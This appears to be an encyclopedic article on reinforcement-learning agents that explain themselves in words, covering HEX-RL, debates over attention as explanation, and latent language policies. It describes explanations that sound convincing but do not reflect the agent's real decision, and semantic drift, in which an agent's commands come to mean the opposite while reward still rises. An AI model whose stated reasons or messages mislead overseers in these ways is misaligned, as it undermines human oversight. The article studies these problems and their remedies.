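# Reinforcement-learning agents that reason and explain themselves in natural language

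## What it means for a learning agent to be explainable by design

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts on an environment, such as a game or a robot's surroundings, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Most agents now make their decisions with a neural network, which does arithmetic on a very large set of numbers, and a person who inspects those numbers cannot tell why the agent did one thing rather than another. Some researchers add a component that describes the agent's behaviour in words afterwards. Others build agents that are explainable by design, meaning that readable text is part of how the agent selects an action, so the explanation already exists when it acts.

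### A corridor with five squares

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) illustrates the basic ideas with a world of five squares in a column. The episode ends when the agent enters the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The agent's state is the square it occupies, which can be any of the middle three (numbered here 1 to 3 from the top), and its two actions are up and down. A policy maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Here, a policy is a list of three actions, one for each middle square, and the best policy is down, down, down.

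The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode. Designers usually discount it by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, an agent that starts on square 1 and walks straight down receives 0, then 0, then 1, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A value function estimates the expected return from a state, or from an action taken in that state. Under the best policy, the three squares have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

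Nobody has to play out whole episodes to find these values, because each one depends on its neighbours. The Bellman equation expresses the dependence in one line:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is an action, R is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that the action leads to. (Where chance plays a part, the equation averages over the possible next states.) On square 2, moving down is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and moving up is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The value of the square is the larger number, 0.9, and the agent should move down. If the discount γ were 1, both moves from square 2 would be worth exactly 1, because an agent that went up could turn round later, so the agent could not use the values to choose between them.

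An agent that does not know the layout can learn the values from experience. In Q-learning, it keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. After every step, it shifts the relevant entry part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and each shift covers half the distance. The first move down from square 3 raises the entry for that move from 0 to 0.5. A later move down from square 2 brings no reward, but it raises the corresponding entry to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 × 0.5. The effect of the reward spreads backwards through the table until the agent acts well from every square.

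A person can read a table with six entries, but backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions. For a game of that size, designers replace the table with a neural network, which takes in the state as a list of numbers, passes it through layers of weighted sums and outputs a number for each action. The network uses the same weights at every position, and a single weight has no meaning that anyone could put into words.

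Size is only part of the problem. In the corridor, the literal reason for moving down from square 2 is that 0.9 is greater than 0.729. This leaves out the reward at the bottom, which a person would want to hear about. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about Q-learning, where a correct explanation of any move is that it had the highest value in that state. That explanation probably wouldn't satisfy a passenger or a patient.

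### After the fact or by design

A post-hoc explanation is an account produced after the fact for a policy that did not use it to act. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers, many of which explain a policy's network with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. The surrogate is often a decision tree, a flowchart of simple tests. One tree in the survey has 1.1% as many parameters as the network it imitates. The survey also reports the usual trade-off that a deeper tree comes closer to the network's performance but is harder to read.

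If the designer discards the network and lets the tree choose the actions, the same tree changes from a post-hoc explanation to an explanation by design. It could have misdescribed the network's decisions, but it cannot misdescribe the decisions of an agent that acts by following its branches. The distinction depends on which object picks the action, not on the form of the explanation.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one action ("I moved down because the reward is below me"), while a global explanation describes the whole policy ("I move down from every square"). Saulières adds an intermediate category for explanations of a particular sequence of steps.

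A single agent can mix these kinds of explanation. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) presents HEX-RL, an agent that plays text adventure games and stores what it has learned about the game world as short facts. In *Zork I*, the agent is up a tree beside a nest that holds a jewelled egg. Its stored facts include that the tree is in the forest and that the egg is interactable. It chooses the action "take egg" and gives the explanation "egg is interactable", while its value function outputs only the number 5.7457. This explanation is local and draws on facts that fed into the decision. Although HEX-RL is described as inherently explainable, it also produces longer, post-hoc explanations by analysing recorded games after training. If the agent took the egg in every game in which it opened the egg, the analysis can offer "open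 egg" as the reason for "take egg".

### The first verbal explanations

Early attempts to explain learned policies in ordinary language were post-hoc. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system meant to let people question the robots they work beside. It handled hand-written control logic as well as tabular and deep reinforcement learning. To answer a question such as "When do you move down?", the system collects the states in which the robot takes that action and describes each one with predicates, which are yes-or-no tests with English names such as "the goal is below". It then looks for the shortest logical expression that covers those states and puts it into a sentence template.

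Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe three limits of this method in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of predicates, it can give the same explanation for two different actions, and it yields no condition for an action that occurs in every describable state. Their replacement groups similar states and reports only the frequent conditions, and its computation grows linearly. It also converts the sentences back into rules and runs those rules in the environment, so that anyone can check how well the sentences match the policy. Terra and colleagues suggest that rules that perform well enough could replace the network, as in the decision-tree example above. They tried three large language models for wording the conditions but returned to a template because the models dropped some of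 the information.

*Rationalization*, by Ehsan and colleagues, takes its sentences from records of how people talk, whereas Hayes and Shah took theirs from records of what the robot does. Twelve people thought aloud while playing the arcade game *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses a road and a river. This gave 225 pairs of an action and a remark. The researchers distilled the remarks into a grammar, used the grammar to generate training sentences, and trained a translation network to turn the state of the game and the latest move into a sentence. On three test maps, the network's sentences matched the right rule of the grammar 69% to 80% of the time, against 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common rule. The network was therefore good at sounding like a player in the same situation, but the test did not measure whether its sentences matched the agent's own calculation. Ehsan and colleagues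 acknowledged that a rationalization need not reflect the true decision process, and offered it as a fast and accessible substitute.

Fifty-three adults watched three robots that behaved identically and differed only in their output: one gave rationalizations, one only announced its actions, such as "I will move right", and one gave numerical values. The rationalizing robot received the most first-place rankings. One participant wrote, "He felt like a friend rather than a robot."

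*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads an agent's recorded experience and writes a global summary of the agent's strategy and typical failures. Users strongly preferred these summaries to explanations by demonstration. Admoni also observes that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to check whether it reflects what the agent does.

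### Where text can enter, and what to ask of it

In all of these systems the policy would act the same way if someone deleted the text. An agent is explainable by design only if the text feeds into its decisions, which can happen in five places. The agent's picture of the world can be a set of readable facts, as in HEX-RL. Its commands can be sentences, as in a latent language policy, where an instructor writes an order such as "go to the bottom square" and an executor turns it into low-level moves. Its rules can be written statements of what to do under which conditions. Its reasoning can be a trace, or chain of thought, that a language model writes before it gives an action. Its evaluations can be in words, as when a language value function outputs "moving up wastes two steps" where an ordinary value function would output 0.729. A language bottleneck is any point where information must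 be put into text before it can influence the policy.

Every such design can be judged separately on legibility, faithfulness and performance. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text, whether or not it is true of the agent. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what determined the agent's behaviour. Performance is average return or a score derived from it, and is usually compared with that of the best similar agent that doesn't have to use readable text.

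*Frogger* also provides a clear example of text that is readable but not faithful. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 explained moves from 60 players to train two generators. One received only a 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog, and the other received the whole board. The researchers had found that a Q-learning agent plays the game well with a limited window, so an object far across the board could not have affected such an agent's choice. Yet when 65 people compared the two styles, 48 said the whole-board explanations gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the narrow ones. One whole-board explanation for a step to the right was that the frog wanted "to be more centered" and so have more time to react to cars. A Q-learning agent steps right because "right" has the highest value in its table, and no entry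 in that table represents time to react. Participants rated the explanations favourably even though the moves they saw had come from human players, which left no agent decision for the text to be faithful to.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" to mean how convincing people find an explanation, which is what ratings like these measure. They argue that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the program reached that prediction.

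Simulatability is a more measurable standard: how well someone who has read the explanation can predict what the agent will do. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to explain themselves, adopts this standard and gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but an accurate description of it lets an auditor predict which requests the model will wrongly refuse or accept. An explanation can allow accurate predictions without being faithful. "I always move down because it is warmer there" predicts every step of the agent in the corridor but gives a false reason for them. An auditor would discover the error only if somebody moved the reward.

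Building explanation into an agent's design doesn't guarantee that its explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any post-hoc method, and that faithfulness will be a matter of degree. One of their cases is attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until a series of experiments in 2019 cast doubt on them. HEX-RL uses attention weights to choose which facts to present as its reasons, but its network also receives the game's text directly, without going through the stored facts. So the fact that the egg is interactable was certainly among the agent's inputs when it took the egg, but it may not have been the reason the agent took it.

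## Agents that keep their picture of the world as readable facts

Whether the fact about the egg influenced HEX-RL's choice depends on how the agent processes facts. In a text adventure, the player types commands and sees a description of one place at a time, so the player needs to remember rooms and objects that are out of sight. HEX-RL stores this information as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩. The triples form a knowledge graph, in which subjects and objects are points and relations are labelled lines between them.

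### From game text to a graph

After every command, HEX-RL updates its graph by having a small language model called ALBERT read the game's latest text and answer questions such as "Where am I located?", "What is here?" and "What do I have?" Peng and colleagues fine-tuned ALBERT on JerichoQA, a set of questions and answers about text games. Jericho is the software framework through which learning agents play these games. Each answer becomes the object of a triple whose relation is set by the question, so answering "egg" to "What do I have?" produces ⟨you, have, egg⟩. The agent then merges the new triples into its graph from the previous turn.

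The agent also sorts the triples into four smaller graphs, one each for object attributes, what the player carries, what is in the room, and locations. When the player stands behind the white house in *Zork I*, these graphs record that the egg can be opened, the player has it, there is a window at that location, and a forest lies to the east.

Earlier agents also played from knowledge graphs, but their designers mainly wanted higher scores. KG-A2C extracted its triples with a rule-based method. SHA-KG divided its graph into parts and weighted them with attention, but it ignored the relations and averaged the weights over large portions of the graph, so nobody could trace a decision to a single triple. Q*BERT built its graph by answering questions, but its policy also ignored the relations. HEX-RL combines Q*BERT's question answering with SHA-KG's division into parts and computes weights for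 every node in every part, so it can name particular facts.

### How the facts reach the policy

Before the policy can use the graph, a graph attention network converts each point into a vector (a list of numbers) and mixes in numbers from neighbouring points. A separate recurrent network, which carries over some information from earlier turns, encodes four pieces of text: the room description, the inventory, the last command and the game's reply to it.

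HEX-RL combines the text and the graph using attention, which gives each item a score and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if three facts had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first fact would contribute most to the weighted sum that the network passes on.

One round of attention weighs the pieces of text in the light of the graph:

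h = tanh(W₁o ⊕ (W₂g + b₁))

α = softmax(W₃h + b₂)

q = g + Σᵢ αᵢ ⊙ oᵢ

Here oᵢ is the encoding of text piece i, g is the encoding of the whole graph, and each W and b stands for numbers that training adjusts. The symbol ⊕ adds a vector to a matrix, and ⊙ multiplies an encoding by its weights. The result, q, guides another round of attention over the four smaller graphs, whose encodings are g′₁ to g′₄:

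h′ = tanh(W₄g′ ⊕ (W₅q + b₃))

β = softmax(W₆h′ + b₄)

v = q + Σᵢ βᵢ ⊙ g′ᵢ

The vector v feeds an actor, the policy that picks the command, and a critic, a value function that estimates the return. During training, a command becomes more likely if its outcome beats the critic's estimate and less likely if it falls short. Peng and colleagues trained the agent for 100,000 steps on each game, with rewards from the game's score and, in one version, a bonus for adding new facts to the graph. Nothing in this training rewards attention weights that make good explanations.

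The actor builds a command by choosing a template, such as "take ___", and filling in the blank. A typical game has about 200 templates with up to two blanks and a vocabulary of 700 words. This allows about 98 million commands, compared with 240 billion if the agent could string together any four words. A graph mask narrows the choice further by allowing only objects in the knowledge graph to fill a blank, so the agent cannot take the egg if the question-answering model leaves it out of the graph.

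### From attention weights to a sentence

To explain a command, HEX-RL adds up the β weights for each point, selects the points with the highest totals and retrieves their triples. It turns the triples into sentences using a template for each of the four smaller graphs. For example, ⟨Player, has, object⟩ becomes "I have object". ⟨object, is, attribute⟩ becomes "object is attribute", which gives "egg is interactable" for the command "take egg".

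The method works best when the reason for a command is a fact about an object. In the game *Library*, the agent explains "use key" with "I have key" and "key is interactable". Movement is harder to explain. When the agent goes west from the rare books room, its explanation is "I am in the Rare Books now", which would apply equally to a step in any direction.

Peng and colleagues attribute the poor explanations either to the agent not extracting the kind of fact that contains the real reason, or to the question-answering model extracting a fact wrongly. One of their good examples seems to contain a wrongly extracted fact. In the kitchen in *Zork I*, the agent explains "open bottle" partly with "I have bottle", but the room description places the bottle on the table.

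### Do the weights show the reason?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the practice of reading attention weights as reasons. They trained recurrent networks on tasks such as judging whether a film review was favourable, and found that a word's attention weight often agreed only weakly with other measures of its importance, including how much the output changed when they removed the word. They then held the rest of the network fixed and shuffled the attention weights or searched for very different ones, and often found a set that left the output almost unchanged. Anyone who reads the original weights as the reason for a prediction therefore has to explain why the other set, which points to different words, would be wrong.

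Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in different weights for one input at a time does not produce a model that anybody could have trained. When they trained complete networks to reach similar predictions with different attention weights, those weights were less informative about the task than the original ones. They also proposed first testing the model with equal weights in place of the learned ones. If it does just as well, attention contributes too little on that task to explain anything, as happened on some of the datasets that Jain and Wallace had used.

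HEX-RL is open to the original objection because its formula for v starts with q, which already contains the encoded text and the whole graph. The β weights affect only what the network adds to q. If someone shuffled those weights, q would still reach the actor unchanged, and the agent might well choose the same command. The graph network also mixes information between neighbouring points, so a heavy weight on the egg could reflect information from a point next to it.

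Another problem is that HEX-RL computes the weights from the state before the actor picks a command. If the actor had picked "go down" instead, the weights would have been identical, and HEX-RL would presumably have given "egg is interactable" as the explanation for leaving the egg behind.

The published scores provide a rough version of the equal-weights check. Q*BERT, which builds its graph in a similar way but has no attention over smaller graphs, scores slightly higher on average than HEX-RL. An agent evidently doesn't need the β weights to play at this level, although a trained HEX-RL may still rely on them. A direct test would be to retrain HEX-RL with equal weights and see whether it played worse. Peng and colleagues evaluated the agent by its game scores and by participants' ratings, which favoured its explanations over ones that quoted the game's text, but neither measure shows whether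 the weights affect how well it plays.

The graph mask links facts to actions more firmly. Deleting the egg from the graph makes "take egg" impossible, whatever the attention weights are. But it would also rule out "open egg" and "throw egg", so the egg's presence in the graph explains why the agent was able to take it, but not why it chose that action.

### Explaining a step by what comes later

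Attention to present facts also cannot explain an action whose benefit comes much later. In *Zork I*, the player has to pick up a lamp early on, for no points, to get through a dark place later. HEX-RL therefore also draws longer, "temporally extended" explanations from recorded games. These justify a step by naming a later step that depends on it. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the agent climbs the tree because it must do so to "take egg at Up a tree".

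To find such pairs, the system records 300 games played by the trained policy and passes them through three filters. The Bayesian filter looks for later steps that seldom occur without the earlier one. For an earlier step A and a later step B, it calculates

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · C(A) / C(B)

where C counts how often a step appears in the recorded games. The result is the share of the games containing B that also contain A. For "take egg" and "open egg", the probability is 1. Step B remains a candidate if the probability is above 0.5, and the system works backwards from the goal to find the most likely chain of dependent steps.

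The language-model filter uses CALM, a version of GPT-2 trained on transcripts of people playing text games. CALM receives the situation and command at step A and the situation at step B, and generates a list of likely commands. The filter keeps step B if B's command is on the list. The semantic filter then keeps B if the two steps share an object or a location, or if B earned a reward or had an extreme value estimate.

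In one recorded game, the agent leaves the kitchen, walks round the house and follows a forest path to the nest. The filters reduce its five commands to two, "up" and "take egg". They work less well when many routes lead to the same place. In another game, the agent wanders through the forest and round the house before opening a window. The Bayesian filter fails to identify the essential steps, and the explanation includes only opening the window.

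This analysis runs only after the policy is trained and does not affect the agent's decisions. Participants found that these explanations made the agent's goals clearer, but the filters do not measure what the agent was aiming at. The Bayesian filter cannot distinguish steps the game requires from steps the agent takes out of habit. CALM favours steps a human player would likely take. That probably makes the explanations sound more natural, but it selects for resemblance to a person, much as the *Frogger* rationalizations did.

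### What the scores show

Peng and colleagues compared HEX-RL with other agents on nine Jericho games. The table gives scores for Q*BERT, HEX-RL with the bonus for new facts, and LSTM-A2C, which uses the game's text without a graph. Each score is an average over the last 100 episodes of testing, across five runs. All three agents learned with the same actor-critic method.

| Game | Text-only agent | Q*BERT | HEX-RL | HEX-RL's best score | Maximum possible |
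|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 27 | 35 | 30.2 | 40 | 350 |
| *Library* | 8.2 | 18 | 13.8 | 21 | 30 |
| *Detective* | 141 | 274 | 276.9 | 330 | 360 |
| *Balances* | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 51 |
| *Pentari* | 50.4 | 50 | 44.7 | 60 | 70 |
| *ZTUU* | 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 9 | 100 |
| *Ludicorp* | 14.4 | 18 | 17.6 | 18 | 150 |
| *DeepHome* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 300 |
| *Temple* | 8 | 8 | 7.6 | 8 | 35 |
| Average completion | 22.6% | 30.8% | 28.2% | 35.8% | 100% |

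Peng and colleagues describe this as matching the state of the art. HEX-RL was 2.6 percentage points behind Q*BERT on average scores but 0.9 points ahead on best scores, at 35.8% against 34.9%. A single lucky episode can set a best score, so the average is a better guide to how the policy usually plays. Even the average depends on only a few games, since the three agents are almost level on *Balances*, *ZTUU*, *DeepHome* and *Temple*, and *Library* alone accounts for about 60% of the gap between HEX-RL and Q*BERT. Overall, HEX-RL seems to have played about as well as the other knowledge-graph agents of its time, all of which were far from finishing most of these games.

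Q*BERT also keeps its facts in a readable graph, so comparing HEX-RL with it cannot show how much performance an agent loses by keeping its facts readable. The text-only agent is closer to an agent without that requirement, and HEX-RL beat it by 5.6 points. I would not credit the whole gain to readability, because the graph also comes with a long-term memory, a separately trained language model and a mask that removes most of the useless commands.

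 DRRN, another agent without a graph, averaged 25.5% overall but scored 21.6 on *ZTUU*, about four times as much as HEX-RL.

### Text adventures in the age of language models

These scores are now of historical interest because a large language model can play a text adventure without a knowledge graph or any training on that particular game. It rereads the transcript so far and writes some reasoning before each command. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on 25 games from Infocom, the publisher of *Zork*, with a limit of 500 steps per game. It measured progress by checkpoints for essential puzzles, because the games' own points are a poor guide to progress. GPT-5, the best model tested, passed 37.8% of the checkpoints on average and finished none of the games. With the official hint booklets in its input, it passed 70.0% and finished five.

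Those percentages can't be compared with HEX-RL's results because the games and the measure differ, but other studies used some of HEX-RL's games and scored them in the original points. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) tested leading chatbots of the time, all since superseded, on *Zork I*. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 of the 350 points, while HEX-RL averaged 30.2 and never got beyond 40. Unlike the chatbots, HEX-RL had practised on the game for 100,000 steps, but the chatbots' training data may have included descriptions of *Zork* or even solutions to it.

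Language models improve further when they can try a game repeatedly. In *Actions Should EARN Their Credit*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemma 4 31B a total of 50 attempts at each game, with 50 steps per attempt. Their method records which actions led to points and, in the last four attempts, replays the best stored sequence for as long as it fits the situation. Those four attempts averaged 340 points on *Detective*, 27 on *ZTUU* and 23 on *DeepHome*. Because of the replay, these averages are best compared with HEX-RL's best scores, which were 330, 9 and 1. *Meta-TTL* (2026) describes a language agent that went from 10 to 25 points over six attempts at *Balances*, where HEX-RL never scored more than 10. The agent was helped by written guidance that changed between attempts.

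Memory remains a weakness of models that work from a transcript. Phan and colleagues found that the input could exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and that models often made false statements about earlier events. In *Zork I*, models wrongly located a dropped matchbook in the Studio instead of the Atlantis Room. Gerrits saw ChatGPT return several times to a mailbox it had already emptied. A triple such as ⟨matchbook, in, Atlantis Room⟩ would record the matchbook's location in a form that both the agent and a person could look up. An explicit store of facts may therefore still help a much stronger player, provided the model filling it makes fewer mistakes than the one reading the transcript.

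### Readable memories and concepts outside text games

Most environments don't provide descriptions in words. *Semantic HELM*, which Fabian Paischer and colleagues published in 2023, builds a readable memory from images. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, finds the words closest to each image the agent sees. A language model with fixed parameters reads these words as they accumulate, and the policy receives the language model's internal state along with an encoding of the current image. On a task that required recognising images it had already seen, the agent learned about a hundred times faster than earlier methods. On tasks that did not require memory, the agent mostly performed about as well as strong alternatives.

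In Semantic HELM, information about past images reaches the policy only through the words in the agent's memory, which makes those words a language bottleneck. A person can read them to check whether the agent stored an object it would need later, which helps locate the cause of a failure. The language model then turns the words back into numbers. The reader knows what the agent could remember but, as with HEX-RL's graph, can't tell from the words alone which of them affected the action.

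*State2Explanation*, by Devleena Das, Sonia Chernova and Been Kim, is also from 2023 and uses text during training. The researchers defined concepts for each task, such as blocking an opponent's win in the board game Connect Four, and trained a model to match states and actions with explanations built from those concepts. The matches helped determine extra rewards for the agent, which learned faster with them in Connect Four and in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft. People who received the explanations also performed better at the same tasks. After training, the policy acts without using the explanations. The concepts helped shape its behaviour, so they are more closely connected to the agent than the *Frogger* players' remarks were, but the sentence that accompanies a particular move is still a post-hoc explanation.

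## Agents that plan in written commands

A stored fact leaves open what the agent will do with it, but a reader can compare a written command such as "take the egg" with the agent's next action. In a latent language policy, the instructor writes such commands as the task goes along and the executor turns them into low-level actions. With o for the observation, m for the message and a for the action, the two steps are:

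m ~ I(m | o), then a ~ E(a | m, o)

The bar means "given", and ~ means the agent samples from a probability distribution. The message is "latent" because it is an intermediate step in a task that does not itself require language. The executor's formula contains o as well as m, so the executor also sees the situation directly and may act on it regardless of the command. The message is a language bottleneck for the instructor's plans, but other information can affect the action without passing through it.

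### From treasure hunts to a strategy game

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, tried an early form of the idea on treasure hunts. In each task, the map changed between attempts, but the treasure stayed at the same position relative to some landmark. The agent was told neither the landmark nor the position. The researchers first trained an executor on 250 tasks, using human descriptions of where to dig and expert demonstrations. For a new task, the system generated 100 descriptions, tried each one for about ten episodes, kept the one that earned the most reward, and then improved the resulting policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

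On 50 new tasks, this agent reached high rewards sooner than one that represented each task by a list of numbers. Andreas and colleagues attribute the advantage to better exploration. A random sentence about treasure usually leads to purposeful behaviour, whereas random changes to a network's weights mostly lead to nonsense.

They also applied the method to pictures. The system looked at four pictures that shared a concept, wrote a description, and used it to judge whether a fifth picture fit. It was right 70% of the time, against 64% for the best alternatives, but its descriptions rarely matched the true concept, so readers should be cautious about relying on them. A partly wrong description could still work if, for example, its mention of a circle was enough to decide the answer.

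In the treasure hunts, one sentence covered a whole task. The agent in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) issues new commands throughout a game. It plays MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game where players gather resources, construct buildings and train seven types of unit, each strong against some types and weak against others. The researchers recorded 5,392 games in which two people shared one side. One person wrote orders but could not control the units. The other controlled the units and was responsible for carrying out the orders, not for winning. The games yielded 76,045 instructions paired with the actions that followed, including "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south".

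Hu and colleagues trained both parts of the agent to imitate these players. The instructor either keeps the current instruction or picks a new one. In the best version, it picks from the 500 most common instructions. For each unit, the executor uses the last five instructions, since an older one, such as an order to keep scouting, may still apply to that unit. It then chooses one of seven kinds of action and a target. The table gives results against an agent that imitated the players' actions directly, without instructions.

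| How the executor represents the command | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| A separate label for each command | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| A set of words in no order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

About half of the gain came from having commands at all, since labels with no internal structure raised the win rate by 8 points. The other half came from writing the commands in words, which let the executor apply what it had learned about "dragon" in one command to other commands that mention dragons.

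Using written instructions therefore improved performance, but the comparison somewhat favours this approach because the direct imitator never saw the instructions that the people it copied were following. Part of the gain may come from this extra training data. Hu and colleagues also found that the executor sometimes acted without an instruction. They attributed this partly to the human players' habits and partly to a failure to learn how actions depend on instructions.

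### Why reward does not protect meaning

An agent trained by imitation is limited by the quality of the play it copies. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, therefore trained the MiniRTS agent's instructor and executor together to win games. This risks semantic drift, in which words come to trigger behaviour that differs from their ordinary meaning. The reward depends on the situation and the action, not on the message. If the instructor begins to order swordmen whenever it needs spearmen, and the executor begins to train spearmen in response, the pair wins as often as before.

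Jacob and colleagues analysed the problem in a very small signalling game. The instructor sees a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes one of two buttons. The pair earns a reward of 1 for pushing red after a triangle or blue after a square.

Each part has one number to learn. The instructor's number, θ_I, is the probability that it sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The executor's number, θ_E, is the probability that it pushes the button named in the message. The pair succeeds if both parts use the words normally or if both reverse them:

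P(success) = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

Training moves each number in the direction that raises the expected reward. Jacob and colleagues work with half of the success probability, which affects the speed of learning but not its direction, and obtain these rates of change:

dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½

dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½

Each part adapts to the current habits of the other. Suppose that θ_E starts at 0.7 and θ_I at 0.2, so the executor usually follows the words but the instructor usually sends the wrong ones. The instructor's rate is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and it begins to use the words correctly. The executor's rate is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and it begins to reverse them, which it does faster than the instructor improves. Adding the two equations shows where this leads:

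θ_I + θ_E − 1 = (0.2 + 0.7 − 1)eᵗ = −0.1eᵗ

The sum started below 1 and falls further below it at a growing speed, until both probabilities reach 0.

| Training time t | Instructor θ_I | Executor θ_E | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 59% |
| 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 77% |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At the end, the instructor sends "push blue" for every triangle and the executor responds by pushing red. The pair earns the full reward, but anyone who reads its commands will predict the wrong button every time. The reward rises throughout, so a designer who watches only the reward cannot tell that anything is wrong. Jacob and colleagues prove that the executor ends up reversing the words whenever θ_I + θ_E starts below 1. If the sum starts above 1, both numbers rise to 1 and the words keep their meaning.

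### One executor for two tasks

Their remedy is to make the executor serve a second task with the opposite rewards, in which blue is right for a triangle and red for a square. Each task has its own instructor. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that the first and second instructors send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Normal use of the words now means θ₁ = 1 in the first task and θ₂ = 0 in the second. The rates of change are:

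dθ₁/dt = ½(θ_E − ½)

dθ₂/dt = −½(θ_E − ½)

dθ_E/dt = ½(θ₁ − θ₂)

The starting values are the same as before, with θ_E at 0.7 and both instructors at 0.2. Sending "push blue" for a triangle is wrong in the first task but right in the second, so the two tasks' effects on the executor cancel and θ_E does not change at first. The executor still follows the words more often than not, which favours normal usage by both instructors, so θ₁ rises and θ₂ falls. As soon as they differ, θ_E also begins to rise, and all three numbers end at the values that match ordinary English.

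Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever θ_E starts above ½ and the two instructors start at the same value, whatever it is. Their proof covers an extremely simple case with two observations, two messages and two actions, where learning proceeds in infinitely small steps. Each part has a single adjustable number, which builds in the assumption that different messages should lead to different behaviour.

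A second copy of the first task would give no protection, because both instructors would push the executor in the same direction. The opposite task would also fail to help if the instructors started at 0.1 and 0.9. Each would then be misusing the words in its own task, and under the same equations θ_E would go to 0.

### Drift in MiniRTS

To test the remedy in a richer setting, Jacob and colleagues started from the imitation-trained agent and gave it a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. One version trained only on the original game. The multitask version also trained on two variants that changed which units beat which, with a separate instructor for each set of rules and one shared executor. The instructors still chose from 500 sentences that people had written, so the commands would stay readable however much their meanings shifted.

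The table shows win rates in the original game against scripted opponents. In the last two columns, the researchers replaced each executor's own instructor with the imitation-trained one.

| Agent | Own instructor | Own instructor, 3× training | Imitation instructor | Imitation instructor, 3× training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3% | – | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning on one game | 65.7% | 86.9% | 48.4% | 59.2% |
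| Multitask reinforcement learning | 76.5% | 90.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% |

Replacing the instructor tests whether an executor still understands words in their ordinary sense, because a private code works only between partners who share it. The imitation-trained instructor learned its usage from people and never adapted to either executor, so an executor that has come to read "swordman" as "spearman" will build the wrong army when paired with it. With this instructor, the multitask executor won 60.7% of its games, and the executor trained on one game won 48.4%.

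The multitask executor also had more practice, because it learned from three sets of rules and standard training used the same number of games for each set. When both executors have played the same total number of games, the one trained on a single game wins more often with its own instructor, 86.9% to 76.5%. With the imitation instructor, the multitask executor still leads, 60.7% to 59.2%. It also leads by 2 to 4 points on three further variants, with instructors trained separately for those rules. Multitask training does seem to help preserve the commands' meaning, but by less than the standard comparison suggests.

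Another weakness of the test is that the imitation instructor is a poorer strategist, so even an executor that followed every command would win less often with it. Still, the commands clearly influence play. On one of the new variants, the multitask executor won 88.3% of its games with an instructor trained for those rules and 33.2% with one that gave random orders.

Jacob and colleagues also measured drift without counting wins. They gave both executors randomly chosen orders to train a particular unit and recorded which unit each executor trained. For each unit named in an order, they calculated the probability of a wrong response, then added these probabilities across all the units. An executor that always followed orders would score 0. The executor trained on one game scored 2.98 and the multitask executor 1.98, so multitask training reduced the mismatch by about a third.

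Some words drifted more than others, and "swordman" was among the worst. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordmen overall, so an executor that accidentally reads "swordman" as "spearman" tends to do better. The reward therefore favoured this misreading, whereas in the signalling game it did not depend on what the words meant.

### Other remedies

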